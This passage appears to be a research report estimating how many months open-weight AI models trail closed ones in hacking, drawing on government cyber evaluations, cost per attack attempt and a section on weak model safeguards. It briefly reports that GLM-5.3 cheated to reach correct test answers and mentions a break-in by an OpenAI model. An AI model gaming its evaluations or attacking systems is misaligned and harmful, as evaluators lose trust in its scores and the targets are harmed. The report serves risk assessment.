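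Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts don't help with a step the model can never pass.

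### Kimi K3 and the problem of reliability

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, just before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives partial credit for each stage of building an attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

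| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws where the model could run code of its choice | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 earned all of its ExploitBench score from the earlier stages and never reached the most serious one. An average score can therefore make a model look close to the frontier when it can't yet do what matters most to an attacker.

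In the network results, K3 trailed Mythos Preview by 100 days if one full completion counts as catching up, but it had not caught up if a model has to succeed as often as the best closed ones. Ten attempts are too few to settle the matter. The results also leave out one disadvantage of unreliability, because failed attempts on a real network can raise an alarm and The Last Ones has no penalty for that.

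Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored level with closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. But at building exploits, it nearly matched Mythos Preview, a closed model less than five months old. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports a second Anthropic test, in which models tried to take full control of 100 open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so it is probably closer to the frontier in that skill than in hacking as a whole.

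### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
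| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The longest estimates come from private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't study in advance. Across 17 benchmarks covering many subjects, open-weight models in 2026 trailed by roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Those figures measure how long only closed models had reached each score level. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since, the opposite of AISI's trend for hacking.

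The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. CAISI's software results fit this explanation. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test, which involves translating programs into another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the private test is also harder and leaves more room for a strong model to score higher.

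Whether an open-weight model appears to trail closed ones can depend on the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. But when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the model scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5.

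Old benchmarks also distort estimates of the lag. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model of July 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis, averaging four benchmarks suited to an earlier period, says the same model finally closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from late 2022. Both can be true, but anyone who uses the same tests across several years will misjudge how the lag has changed.

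Weak elicitation of open-weight models makes the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune its set-up for these models and expects it slightly underestimated them. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing some of Z.ai's published results.

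Unreleased closed models have the opposite effect. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and Epoch AI needs enough public test results to score a model. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, the measured lag leaves out those months, although outsiders couldn't use the model then either.

A model can also raise its test score by cheating, without showing the skill that the test is meant to measure. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached some of its answers this way, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

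Six months is a reasonable central estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, though a cautious defender would plan for three or four. No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

### Safeguards on the models that catch up

When an ability reaches open-weight models, it usually comes with weaker safeguards. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testing of DeepSeek V4-Pro or Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one task, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network.

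In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and publicly known jailbreaks did little to change this. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI considers these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only prompting. Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data, but that model also kept most of its hacking skill.

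The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models' cyber risk have so far not covered open-weight models. As an example of open-weight models' benefits, the article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's model.

### When a model fits on a home computer

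The largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer, so it takes longer still before people can run equally capable models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers of small models are especially likely to tune them to benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

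The delay may also have grown since then. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this forecast conservative. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so the delay would be about two years if Osman is right.

This extra delay offers limited protection, because someone who can't run GLM-5.2 at home can rent a server or pay a hosting company, and AISI's figures show that a single task costs little. The delay protects more against people who have no money or who want to leave no record with a provider.

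### What causes the lag

Keeping GPT-5's weights closed, rather than publishing them in August 2025, accounted for the whole delay in open-weight access to its level of capability, as with Mythos Preview. But the length of the delay depended on how fast others could build an equivalent model and whether they chose to publish its weights, so developers cannot count on a six-month lag whenever they withhold a model.

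One obvious cause of the gap is compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should need almost 13 months to catch up. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Published research or distillation may have helped Moonshot, K2.5's developer, or OpenAI may have used more compute than GPT-5's abilities required.

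Developers' choices matter as well, and the same data allow a comparison within two companies. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. The open model scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference worth about eight months of frontier progress. OpenAI could clearly have published something stronger. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, from that September, scored 144.9, while an open-weight model it had released in July scored 145.8. By this measure Alibaba had nothing better to withhold, so its distance from the frontier reflected what it was able to build. (The estimate for Qwen3-Max is very uncertain.)

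Chinese developers have also held back weights for short periods, but this explains little of the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That delay accounts for at most 11 of the 95 days in Raschka's figure.

Open-weight developers may shorten the lag by training on the outputs of closed models, a practice called distillation. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, a closed developer could lengthen its lead by limiting who can use its models, as well as by protecting the weights.

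There is little sign so far that restricting access to a closed model delays open-weight models in matching it. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to the public from February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's narrow tasks 131 days later. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a vetted group, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building exploits after 143 days. The 12-day difference is almost no evidence of a delay, because the tests were different and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, could have learned from GPT-5.5, which was on public sale from late April.

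The lag could also change without any new restriction. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that the lag's long-term course depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed developers may pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. Open-weight developers could fall further behind if they earn too little to pay for larger training runs.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare many closed models of similar ability that differ in whether the public, vetted partners or only the developer's own staff could use them. They would record how long open-weight models took to match each one, adjusting for the compute available to open-weight developers. If the restricted models still took longer to match, limited access would be the likely reason. Policy changes could provide further evidence, for example if a company that had always published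 its weights stopped doing so while its compute spending stayed the same. There are currently too few models like Mythos Preview for such a comparison.
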